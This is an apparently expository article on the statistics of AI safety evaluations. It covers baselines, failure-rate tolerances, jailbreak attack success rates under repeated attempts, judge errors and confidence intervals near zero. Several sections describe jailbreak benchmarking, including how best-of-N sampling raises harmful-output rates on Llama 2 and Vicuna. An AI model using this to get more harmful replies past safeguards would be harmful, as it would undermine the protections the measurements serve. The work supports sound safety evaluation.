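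If some models are truly below chance and others above it, their average can equal chance even though some beat guessing. A t-test of average accuracy against chance then tests a different hypothesis from "no model beats guessing". A significant result may still come from a minority of models, as in the earlier example where 16 of 20 models were guessing.

A score below chance can also mean that the evaluator has chosen the wrong chance level. Cichoń and Dmitruk also asked models directly whether each function in a pair was vulnerable, and counted a pair as correct only if the model flagged the flawed version and cleared the fixed one. Tossing a coin for each function would get 25% of pairs right, which beats 65 of the 68 models they tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 11.1%, but it flagged about 88% of all functions, and a guesser who flagged at that rate would get about 10% of pairs right (0.88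 × 0.12). In general, a guesser who flags each function with probability $p$ gets $p(1-p)$ of pairs right, which ranges from 0% to 25%.

Cichoń and Dmitruk solve this by subtracting the share of pairs a model gets exactly backwards from the share it gets right. A guesser gets as many pairs backwards as right, so every guesser's true net score is zero. GPT-5.2's net score was 9.2 points. Of the 68 models, 30 were clearly above zero, one was clearly below it, and the other 37 were indistinguishable from guessers. Because the net score can be negative, "the average net score is zero" is a usable null hypothesis.

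### Changes in a failure rate

The change in failure rate from an earlier model to a later one can be positive or negative, but it still has a floor. If the earlier model has a true failure rate of $q_0$ and the later one $q_1$, the change is $q_1-q_0$. Since $q_1$ can't be negative, the change can't be lower than $-q_0$.

If every earlier model has a true failure rate of zero, the rate can only rise. An average change of zero then means that no model got worse, which is again a global null hypothesis. If every earlier rate is 2%, a model can improve by at most 2 points but worsen by up to 98. An average gain of 2 points would require every new model to have a true failure rate of zero.

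This lopsidedness makes average changes hard to interpret. Suppose ten models start at 2%. After new safety training, nine fall to zero and the tenth rises to 20%. The average change is zero, although nine models improved as much as they could.

A fall in the average is more informative. If the average falls by 1 point and no model could have fallen by more than 2 points, at least half of the models must have improved. If the models have different starting rates, the highest one sets the largest possible fall. The share of models that improved is at least the average fall divided by this largest possible fall. This applies to true rates, so the evaluator first has to allow for error in the observed rates.

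An observed score of zero can mislead in a similar way. A model with a true failure rate of 1% will show no failures on 200 requests about 13% of the time. If that happens in the first test and an update then leaves the true rate unchanged, the model will look worse about 87% of the time in a second test on 200 new requests, and it can't look better because the first count was already zero.

### Replace zero with a tolerance

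A true failure rate of exactly zero is rarely a serious possibility for a model that samples its outputs. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. It gives each possible token $t$ a score $z_t$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(t)=\frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A language model that samples from a softmax at a temperature above zero gives every token some probability, so every possible reply, including harmful ones, has some probability too. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of complying with a harmful request, a test of 200 requests will almost certainly show no failures, but a service that receives ten million such requests would produce about ten on average.

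The failure rate on a particular prompt may be exactly zero if developers set the software to pick the highest-scoring token every time or to discard unlikely tokens, or if they add a filter that blocks certain outputs. But the true rate covers every item in the intended set, including prompts that nobody has tried.

Because replies are sampled, a model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. Dentella and colleagues asked their models about each sentence ten times, and the answer differed from the previous one roughly a fifth of the time.

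The hypothesis that the failure rate is zero doesn't need a statistical test either, because a single correctly judged failure refutes it and it can't be proved by any number of refusals.

A more useful baseline is a tolerance, which is a failure rate, fixed in advance, above which a model counts as having the problem. True rates can lie on either side of it. With a tolerance of 1%, a tester would need to reject the hypothesis that the model's true rate is 1% or lower to show that it has the problem, or 1% or higher to show that it is acceptable.

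For example, if a model fails on 12 of 200 goals, the first tester succeeds, because a true failure rate of 1% would produce at least that many failures only about once in a million tests. If the model fails on none, the second tester does not succeed, because a true rate of 1% would produce no failures 13% of the time. The second tester would have succeeded with a tolerance of 2%, because a true rate of 2% would produce no failures less than 2% of the time.

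A tolerance removes the logical problem with the average for a group of models. The average can be 1% if half the models are at zero and half are at 2%. But a few bad models can still push the average over the tolerance, so it is better to compare each model with the tolerance, not only the average.

Publishing the tolerance before the test makes it harder for a developer to choose an arbitrary one that its model will pass. The tolerance should also reflect how much harm a failure does and how many requests the model will receive. It has to specify the number of attempts, because a 1% chance of failure per attempt becomes a 4.9% chance of at least one failure over five independent attempts.

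For the most serious harms, any acceptable tolerance may be too low to test. Showing at the 5% level that a failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million requests without a failure. A developer making such a claim will need evidence other than a count of failures.

The same approach works for other scores with a strict bound. For instance, a researcher can decide in advance that a probe's accuracy matters only if it exceeds 60%.

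| Score and baseline | Can the true score be lower? | Usable null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| ASR or refusal failure rate, against zero | No | The model's true rate is at or below the tolerance (or at or above it, to show that the model is acceptable) |
| Multiple-choice accuracy, against chance | Yes | The average accuracy is at or below chance |
| Cross-validated probe accuracy, against chance | No, if the training and test data come from the same distribution | The accuracy is at or below a threshold set above chance |
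| Accuracy of a probe trained on one contrast and tested on another, against chance | Yes | The average accuracy is at or below chance |
| Mutual information, against zero | No | The value is at or below a minimum fixed in advance |
| Absolute difference, against zero | No | The average *signed* difference is zero |
| Change in failure rate, when the earlier rate is at or near zero | No, or barely | The new rate is at or below the tolerance |
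| Change in failure rate, when the earlier rate is well above zero | Yes | The average change is zero |

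## Make sure the rates measure the same thing

An evaluator has to check that two ASRs measure the same thing before comparing them or holding both to the same tolerance. Two laboratories can both report 1% even if they used different numbers of attempts and different judges.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability that depends on four choices: the goals, the conditions (such as what the attacker can see and how the model is set up), how the tester combines attempts into one result per goal, and the criterion for success. If two tests differ in any of these, their ASRs may estimate different probabilities. A larger sample won't fix this, just as it wouldn't fix a drug trial that compared three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another.

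The choice of goals can also raise the floor. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study, which had reported that models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Under OpenAI's usage policy, they found that answering was clearly prohibited for one of the ten prompts about political activities, borderline for seven, and clearly acceptable for two. A model that answered everything the policy allows would therefore be counted as failing on at least 20% of that category.

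### The number of attempts

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this is 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 392 from a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. In that comparison, one attack had an ASR of 89% and the other 31%, and the first was judged more effective. But the first attack had 392 replies per goal to choose from, and the second had one.

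To see how much this matters, they asked two Llama 2 models for 49 replies to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 sampling settings. The one-attempt ASR stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, where replies vary most. The best-of-49 ASR, which counts a prompt as a success if any of its 49 replies is harmful, rose with temperature. Someone who saw only the best-of-49 ASR might conclude that a higher temperature makes each reply more likely to be harmful.

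An attack that gets many attempts should therefore be compared with a plain request that gets the same number. Chouldechova and colleagues gave a Llama 2 model the 160 prompts from the earlier study 50 times each, at a high temperature and with no attack, and the ASR was 83%. The best attack in the earlier study had reached 88% with about 50 attempts, although the two figures come from different judges.

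Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two attacks on Vicuna, another open model. With one reply per goal for the first attack and up to 25 for the second, the ASRs were 32% and 64%. With up to five replies per goal for each attack, they were 66% and 16%. The second attack also had fewer starting points in the five-reply test, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

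### Why the average probability is not enough

The formula applies to one prompt at a time. Suppose model A complies every time with 5% of the prompts and never with the rest, while model B complies with any prompt 1% of the time. On one attempt, A's ASR is 5% and B's is 1%, so B looks safer. After 100 attempts per prompt, A's is still 5% but B's is 63%. Putting A's average probability of 5% into the formula would wrongly give 99.4%.

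This explains the results for temperature. At higher temperatures, the probability of a harmful reply fell for many prompts, but for others it rose from practically zero to slightly above zero. The average barely changed, but more prompts had some chance of producing a harmful reply at least once in 49 attempts.

An evaluator who instead estimates $p$ for each prompt, applies the formula to each estimate, and averages the results will tend to get too low an answer. A prompt with a true $p$ of 0.5% will have no successes in 100 attempts about 61% of the time. Its estimated ASR is then zero for any number of attempts, although the true probability of a success within 1,000 attempts is 99.3%.

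Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER to deal with this. They assume that the probabilities vary between prompts according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They estimate both from the number of successes on each prompt, allowing for the noise in those counts. For a large number of attempts $N$, the predicted ASR is approximately

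$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The version that usually worked best starts from the ASR observed at a smaller number of attempts $n$:

$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For example, if 60% of prompts have succeeded after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the predicted ASR at 1,000 attempts is 80%.

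Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 prompts with three attacks, two models and two judges. They used results from 100 attempts to predict the ASR at 1,000. On average, SABER was off by 1.7 percentage points and the prompt-by-prompt method by 12.0. The prompt-by-prompt predictions were too low in 11 of the 12 combinations and exact in the other. They also found an attack that was less successful than another with one attempt but more successful by the fifteenth.

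Two models are a small sample. The Beta distribution also has a drawback near the floor. It gives practically every prompt some chance of success, so the predicted ASR always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. If a filter blocks some replies completely, the prediction will eventually be too high. SABER also assumes that the judge's labels are correct.

### The judge sets its own floor

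A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its true-positive rate, or TPR, is the share of harmful replies that it flags as harmful. Its false-positive rate, or FPR, is the share of harmless replies that it flags. If the true rate is $a$, the flagged replies consist of a share TPR of the harmful ones and a share FPR of the rest. With one attempt per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as

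$$\text{observed ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a).$$

A perfectly safe model ($a = 0$) has an observed ASR equal to the judge's false-positive rate (FPR), so the FPR is the floor in practice.

Suppose two model families both have a true rate of 1%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies from either. It wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies from family A and 3% from family B, perhaps because B's refusals are longer and discuss the request in more detail. The observed rates are then

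$$0.9\times0.01+0.01\times0.99=1.9\%\quad\text{and}\quad 0.9\times0.01+0.03\times0.99=3.9\%.$$

Family B seems to fail twice as often, although the families are equally safe. With 5,000 replies from each, the difference would be about six standard errors from zero, and testing more would only make the false conclusion look more certain.

Judge errors also undermine the tests against zero and against a tolerance. If 20 perfectly safe models each face 200 goals and the judge has an FPR of 1%, a t-test of their average ASR against zero will typically give a $t$ of about 6. With an FPR of 3%, the judge will flag, on average, six of a perfectly safe model's 200 replies. Six flags are enough to reject the hypothesis that the model's true rate is 1% or lower (p is about 0.02).

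Reporting the judge's overall accuracy doesn't solve this. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Accuracy is even less informative near the floor: if 1% of replies are harmful, a judge that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

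Some evidence suggests that judges treat models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also cite evidence that AI judges can favour their own output. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each tested system and attack.

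Repeated attempts increase the chance that a judge wrongly counts a goal as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of 1% would count 39.5% of goals as successes after 50 attempts if every reply was harmless and the judge's mistakes were independent. In the example of the two families, perfectly safe models would have ASRs of 4.9% and 14.1% after five attempts. The relevant error rates for a best-of-$K$ test are therefore the per-goal rates of the whole procedure.

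### How much the choice of judge matters

Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to three models using eight attacks, and scored the replies in three ways. The first counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The second used a classifier trained on human preferences. The third used Qwen3-30B, a language model from Alibaba, to rate whether a reply refused and how specific and convincing it was. For one kind of attack, they counted 144 successes out of 150 with the phrase list, 94 with the classifier and 4 with Qwen3.

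Of the 50 final replies they read from one of the three models, 31 only restated the request. Such a reply contains no refusal, so the phrase list counts it as a success. If Qwen3 was right about all 150 cases, the phrase list wrongly counted at least 140 of the 146 failed attacks as successes.

But Nguyen and colleagues did not check Qwen3's scores against independent human labels, and do not claim statistical significance. It is also not entirely clear that all three methods scored the same replies. The classifier did not always find more successes than Qwen3, either. On another attack, it found none out of 150, while Qwen3 found 56.

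Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *When Scanners Lie* by applying two judges to identical replies. They used Garak, an open-source program that runs many kinds of attack on a model and scores the results, mostly with fixed rules. Garak's own judges and a language model disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them.

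In those 22 categories, Garak's judges were right 72% of the time and the language model 89%. Here, "right" means agreeing with another language model, which matched a human annotator on 93% of a sample of 200 replies. An error rate of 7% may be tolerable when comparing an ASR of 40% with one of 65%, but it can easily hide a difference between 1% and 2%.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula for the observed ASR can be solved for the true rate:

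$$\hat{a}=\frac{\text{observed ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to failure rates, on the assumption that the TPR is higher than the FPR. The correction works in the example of the two families, but only with the right FPR for each:

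| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Judge's FPR | 1% | 3% |
| Observed rate | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| Corrected with the family's own FPR | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Corrected with A's FPR | 1.0% | 3.2% |

The last row shows what happens if the evaluator measures the judge's errors on family A and assumes they are the same on family B. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing error rates depends on this assumption, and that the correction becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close. With a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 30%, the correction divides by their difference, 0.2, which multiplies any noise in the observed rate by five.

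When the true rate is near zero, the correction is unstable even with a good judge. In a test of 200 replies from family B, sampling error alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of 1.6 points, which is larger than the true rate. The evaluator also has to estimate the FPR, and doing so from 100 human-labeled harmless replies raises the standard error to 2.5 points. Estimating an FPR of 3% with a standard error of 0.1 points would take about 29,000 such replies.

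When the observed rate is below the FPR, the corrected rate is negative. If a model from family B were perfectly safe, this would happen in about 44% of tests on 200 replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that the correction is unbiased when the error rates are known, which means that the estimates that are too low balance those that are too high. Reporting the negative estimates as zero removes part of that balance and introduces an upward bias, even though a true failure rate can't be negative.

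For perfectly safe models tested on 200 replies each, the corrected rates would then average 0.30% in family A and 0.55% in family B. Averaging over many models would not bring either rate to zero, and B would still look worse than A. Evaluators should therefore keep the negative estimates when they average or compare models.

A judge that misses most harmful replies causes the opposite problem. If it catches only 20% of them and never raises a false alarm, a model whose true rate of harmful replies is 2% will show no failures on 200 requests about 45% of the time. A judge that never flags anything would also give a reading of 0%, and *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that handle transactions, argues that such a reading puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

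### Using human labels

Another way to correct a judge is to have people label a random sample of the replies and see how far the judge's rate in that sample is from theirs. This is called prediction-powered inference. One version estimates the true rate as

$$\hat{a}=\bar{Y}+\lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}}-\hat{p}_{\text{labelled}}),$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the failure rate that people found in the sample, $\hat{p}_{\text{labelled}}$ is the judge's rate in the same sample, and $\hat{p}_{\text{all}}$ is the judge's rate over all the replies. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how informative the judge is, and at zero only the human labels count. Suppose the judge flags 3.9% of 1,000 replies. In a random sample of 100, it flags four and people find one harmful. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 1% + 3.9% − 4%, or 0.9%.

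*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a free Python package that builds this correction into averages, confidence intervals and significance tests. The package requires at least 15 human labels for each model or other condition, and Arawjo advises at least 30. Its main comparison function also needs at least 50 replies scored by the judge. The labelled replies must be a random sample that nobody has used to tune the judge. For yes-or-no outcomes such as attack success, Arawjo has validated only two of the corrected tests, the paired t-test and Welch's t-test, which compares two independent groups.

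Many researchers only check that the judge agrees well with people, and then analyze its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo's simulations show that this is unsafe. Uncorrected tests on yes-or-no data could give false positives about 37% of the time, even at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which researchers often call "almost perfect" agreement.

In a demonstration with 860 real essays on four topics, scores from a panel of six AI judges appeared to show a significant difference in quality between topics (p = 0.0002). Scores from trained human raters showed no significant difference (p = 0.47), and neither did the corrected analysis, which used 30 human labels per topic (p = 0.31).

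These were quality ratings on a five-point scale, though. The method is weaker when failures are rare, because evalstats treats the judge as perfect and corrects nothing if people and the judge agree on every labelled reply. With 30 labels per family and the error rates in the earlier example, this would happen about 72% of the time for family A and 39% for family B. About 28% of the time, neither family's rate would be corrected, and the false difference between 1.9% and 3.9% would remain.

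In such cases, Arawjo suggests adding two invented replies to each labelled sample, one that the judge wrongly flags and one that it misses. This adds some uncertainty to the result but doesn't remove the bias, because the two mistakes cancel out.

When the judge flags few replies, people can often check every flagged one. Out of 1,000 replies from each family, they would read about 19 from A and 39 from B. If they identified the harmful ones correctly, about nine would remain in each family, and the false difference would disappear.

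Checking only the flagged replies leaves out the harmful ones that the judge missed, so people also need to read a random sample of the unflagged replies. If 1% of the unflagged replies were harmful, a sample of 300 would include at least one harmful reply about 95% of the time. The flagged replies that people check are not a random sample of all the replies, so the evaluator should not treat them as one in the standard evalstats correction.

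## Estimate each model's rate and test it against the baseline

Once the tester has chosen the goals, attempts and judge, each model's result is a count, such as 0 harmful replies to 100 requests. The usual 95% interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when the count is zero. In this example the standard error is $\sqrt{0\times1/100}$, or zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, just as it would after 0 harmful replies to three requests.

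One harmful reply in 100 gives an interval from −0.95% to 2.95%, which includes impossible negative rates. The lower limit is negative whenever a test of 14 or more requests produces one, two or three harmful replies.

Both problems occur with real models. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, calculated intervals for a 20-question test in which models spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the usual intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

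### Intervals that work near zero

The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate true rate $\theta$ instead of the observed rate $\hat\theta$. A candidate belongs in the interval if the observed rate lies within $z = 1.96$ of those standard errors:

$$(\hat\theta-\theta)^2 \le z^2\,\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}.$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

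$$\frac{\hat\theta+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\ \pm\ \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}.$$

With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to $z^2/(n+z^2)$. For 0 of 100, that is 3.84/103.84, or 3.7%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the true rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have a 2.5% probability. For 0 of 100, the lower limit is zero, and solving $(1-\theta)^{100}=0.025$ gives an upper limit of 3.6%.

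A Bayesian tester starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each true rate seems before the test. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible, then after $s$ failures in $n$ requests the updated distribution, called the posterior, is $\text{Beta}(1+s,\ 1+n-s)$. For 0 failures in 100 requests, the middle 95% of the posterior runs from 0.03% to 3.6%. If the prior is right, the true rate has a 95% probability of being in that range. People often wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

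For a model with a true failure rate of 1%, the last column of the table gives the coverage, which is the share of 100-request tests whose interval would include 1%.

| 95% interval | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 | Coverage at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0% to 0% | −0.95% to 2.95% | 63% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.70% | 0.18% to 5.45% | 92% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 3.62% | 0.03% to 5.45% | 98% |
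| Beta posterior | 0.03% to 3.59% | 0.24% to 5.39% | 92% |

The usual interval does so badly because 37% of these tests will show no failures, and each of those tests gives an interval that contains only zero.

Near the floor, the Beta interval can miss the true rate because it leaves out the lowest 2.5% of the posterior. It excludes zero even when there were no failures. If the true rate were 0.02%, nearly every test of 100 requests would give an interval that starts above that rate. An interval covering the lowest 95% of the posterior avoids this because it starts at zero. With no failures in 100 requests, it runs from 0% to 2.9%.

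*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) also examines the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two invented successes and two invented failures to the data and then applies the usual formula. It is easy to compute by hand and generally works much better than the usual interval, but it can still go below zero. For 0 successes in 100 trials, it gives −0.7% to 4.6%.

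Bootstrapping doesn't help. It repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results to see how much the average varies, but if all 100 results are refusals, every new sample will also be 100 refusals. Arawjo ran simulations for tests of 15 to 100 items and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals on tests with fewer than 100.

Arawjo and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) both recommend the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no rate. The 2026 paper covers AI agents that operate a computer, which are often run only a few times per task. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or the Beta posterior over Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are usually wider than they need to be.

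For a safety claim, though, there is a good case for Clopper-Pearson. It is the only one of the four that guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is, and this guarantee adds little width to the interval near zero. For 0 of 100, its upper limit is even slightly lower than Wilson's.

### The rule of three

A tester who wants to show that a failure rate is below a tolerance needs only an upper limit, so the whole 5% chance of error can go on that side. If the true rate is $p$ and the requests are independent, the probability of no failures in $n$ requests is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit is the rate at which this equals 0.05:

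$$n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.0.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the limit is about $3/n$. This is called the rule of three, and it means that after $n$ requests without a failure, the true rate is probably below $3/n$. For 0 failures in 100 requests, the rule gives 3% and the exact limit is 2.95%.

Solving for $n$ instead gives the number of failure-free requests needed to show that a rate is below a given limit, which is 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

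Many safety tests are too small to estimate a low failure rate precisely. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that commonly used sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers sometimes use as few as 40 or 50 of them. A model that refuses all 40 could still have a true failure rate of 7%. Refusing all 500 would show only that the rate is below 0.6%.

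A safe model can also fail a test of 299 requests that allows no failures. If its true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the tolerance, it will have at least one failure about 26% of the time. The tester can make this less likely by running a larger test and allowing one failure. A test of 473 requests with at most one failure also shows that the rate is below 1%, and the same model would pass it 92% of the time.

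The tester has to choose between these tests in advance. Someone who runs 299 requests, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 473 gives the model a second chance to pass, so a model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### When the usual interval is good enough

For benchmarks, Miller recommends the usual interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). Under this theorem, the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer and colleagues argue that evaluators should stop using CLT-based intervals on tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

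They tested this with simulated models, drawing 100 true accuracies at random with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 sets. They then calculated several kinds of interval for each set and checked whether each interval contained the true accuracy. They repeated the whole experiment five times.

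With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals missed the true accuracy 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and they did worse with fewer questions. The Wilson and Beta intervals had close to 95% coverage at every sample size.

The drop in coverage from 95% to 92.5% is an average over true accuracies from 0% to 100%, most of which are far from either end. Coverage can fall much further near the ends. At a true rate of 1%, it is 63%, as the table showed.

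Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their paper's title suggests. Miller applies the CLT to benchmarks with "a large number of questions", and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works when its assumptions hold. They decline to name a number of questions above which the CLT is safe to use, since that depends on the test.

Near a floor, the reliability of the usual interval depends more on the number of failures than on the number of questions. If a model has a true failure rate of 0.02%, a test of 5,000 requests will produce one failure on average, and the interval will contain the true rate only 63% of the time, as it did with 100 requests and a rate of 1%. At a rate of 0.2%, with ten failures expected, it will contain the true rate about 93% of the time. Miller's formula works for a model that gets 3,200 of 5,000 questions right, but not for one that fails on 2 of 5,000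 requests. The Wilson interval works about as well as the usual one in the first case and much better in the second, so there is little reason not to use it for both.

### Questions that come in groups

All of these intervals assume that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. A reading test may have 15 questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Similarly, a set of harmful requests may contain ten versions of the same request.

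Miller's solution is a clustered standard error. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in group $c$, and $\bar s$ is the average score, the formula is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}.$$

The extra term multiplies the deviations of every pair of questions in the same group. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

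Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44. The clustered error was about three times as large, so the DROP questions provide only about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages, the clustered error was 1.62 and the ordinary one 0.86. On RACE-H, another reading test, the difference was small (0.51 and 0.46).

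But the clustered formula still relies on the CLT and needs a large number of groups. If no request produces a failure, every deviation is zero, so the clustered error is also zero. Bowyer and colleagues ran a second simulation in which each group of questions had its own true accuracy, which varied around the model's overall accuracy. On small tests, the ordinary and clustered intervals both had too little coverage. Only a Bayesian interval that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every test size.

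That test favoured the Bayesian method, because the data were simulated from the same model that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues got similar results with other distributions of overall accuracy, but they kept the same assumption about how groups of questions vary, which may not hold for real groups.

Bowyer and colleagues knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian method for small clustered tests. Anglin has since found that the standard formulas can be accurate if they are adjusted in two ways. One is to use the right degrees of freedom, which makes the interval wider when there are few groups. The other is to replace the number of items with the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent items that would give the same precision. For groups of $m$ items whose outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, a common formula is

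$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose a tester has 300 harmful requests, ten on each of 30 topics, and the correlation is 0.3. The effective sample size is 81. If the model refuses all 300, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3.6%, compared with 1.0% for 300 independent requests. This correction is only rough, and the tester has to get the correlation from other tests, because it can't be estimated from a test without failures.

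### Repeated samples of one prompt are not new prompts

A tester can easily get more data by sending the same prompts again. This measures the model's behaviour on those prompts more precisely, but it can't show how the model would behave on prompts outside the test.

If a tester asks each of $n$ prompts $K$ times and averages the results, Miller's variance formula for the overall rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right).$$

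Here $x$ is a prompt's probability of a failure (or of a right answer), and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single result on that prompt. Repeating each prompt shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, where the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, asking twice reduces the variance by a third, asking six times reduces it by five-ninths, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

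Treating all $nK$ answers as independent would make the interval too narrow, and near the floor the error can be large. Suppose a tester sends 30 prompts ten times each and gets 300 refusals. The rule of three, applied to 300 answers, gives an upper limit of 1%. But suppose the model always complies with 3% of prompts and never with the rest. A random sample of 30 prompts will include none of that 3% in 40% of tests, so the model would pass that often even though its failure rate is three times the tolerated 1%.

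Counting prompts is safer. If a prompt counts as a failure when any of its ten replies is harmful, the result is 0 failures out of 30 prompts, and the upper limit is 9.5%. This limit is for the ten-attempt rate, but it also holds for the one-attempt rate, which can't be higher.

*Not the Same Protector* (2026) recorded how often certain behaviours appeared in responses to a single vignette, with 30 observations for each combination of model and condition. Where a behaviour never appeared, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 11.4%. Because the study used only one scenario, the paper notes that its intervals don't support conclusions about others.

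Some testers lower the temperature to get rid of the variation between answers. Miller advises against this unless the tester wants to study the model at that low temperature, because it changes the model's behaviour. Near a floor, it can hide failures entirely. Suppose a model must answer each request with a single token, "yes" or "no", and says "yes" to each harmful request 10% of the time. At a temperature of zero it would always give the likelier answer, "no", and its measured failure rate would be zero.

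### Beating chance

To test whether a model is better at a multiple-choice test than guessing, the tester can use the exact binomial distribution. If a guesser has probability $p$ of getting each of $n$ questions right, the one-sided p-value for a score of $k$ is

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}.$$

On 100 four-option questions, a guesser gets 32 or more right 6.9% of the time, and 33 or more 4.5% of the time. A model therefore needs 33 right answers to score significantly above chance at the 5% level. On 1,000 questions, about 27% correct is enough.

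A test of this size will often miss a small advantage over guessing. A model with a true accuracy of 30% would reach 33 out of 100 only about 29% of the time.

The same calculation works for any fixed baseline, including a tolerance. It doesn't work when the baseline is another model's observed score, because that score has sampling error too. That case calls for comparing the two models, preferably on the same questions.

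The formula also assumes that a guesser picks at random. If a model always picks option C, and C is correct for 33 of the 100 questions, the model will appear to beat chance significantly even though its answers don't depend on the questions. Shuffling the options of each question at random prevents this. If the questions have different numbers of options, $p$ differs between them, and the tester needs the Poisson binomial distribution, which allows $p$ to vary.

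### The best of many prompts

Because accuracy can depend heavily on the prompt, researchers often try many prompts on the same questions and report the best result. Comparing that result with a single round of random guessing is unfair, because the model had many chances to get lucky.

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, compare the best of $t$ prompts with the best of $t$ random guessers instead. If $F(k)$ is the probability that one guesser gets at most $k$ questions right, the probability that all $t$ do is $F(k)^t$. The average score of the best guesser is therefore

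$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n}k\left(F(k)^t-F(k-1)^t\right).$$

The maximum random baseline is the average best score among several random guessers. On 100 two-option questions, one guesser will average 50%, but the best of 20 will average about 59%. This is also the lowest score at which a single prompt would be significantly better than chance, and at least one of the 20 guessers will reach it about 60% of the time.

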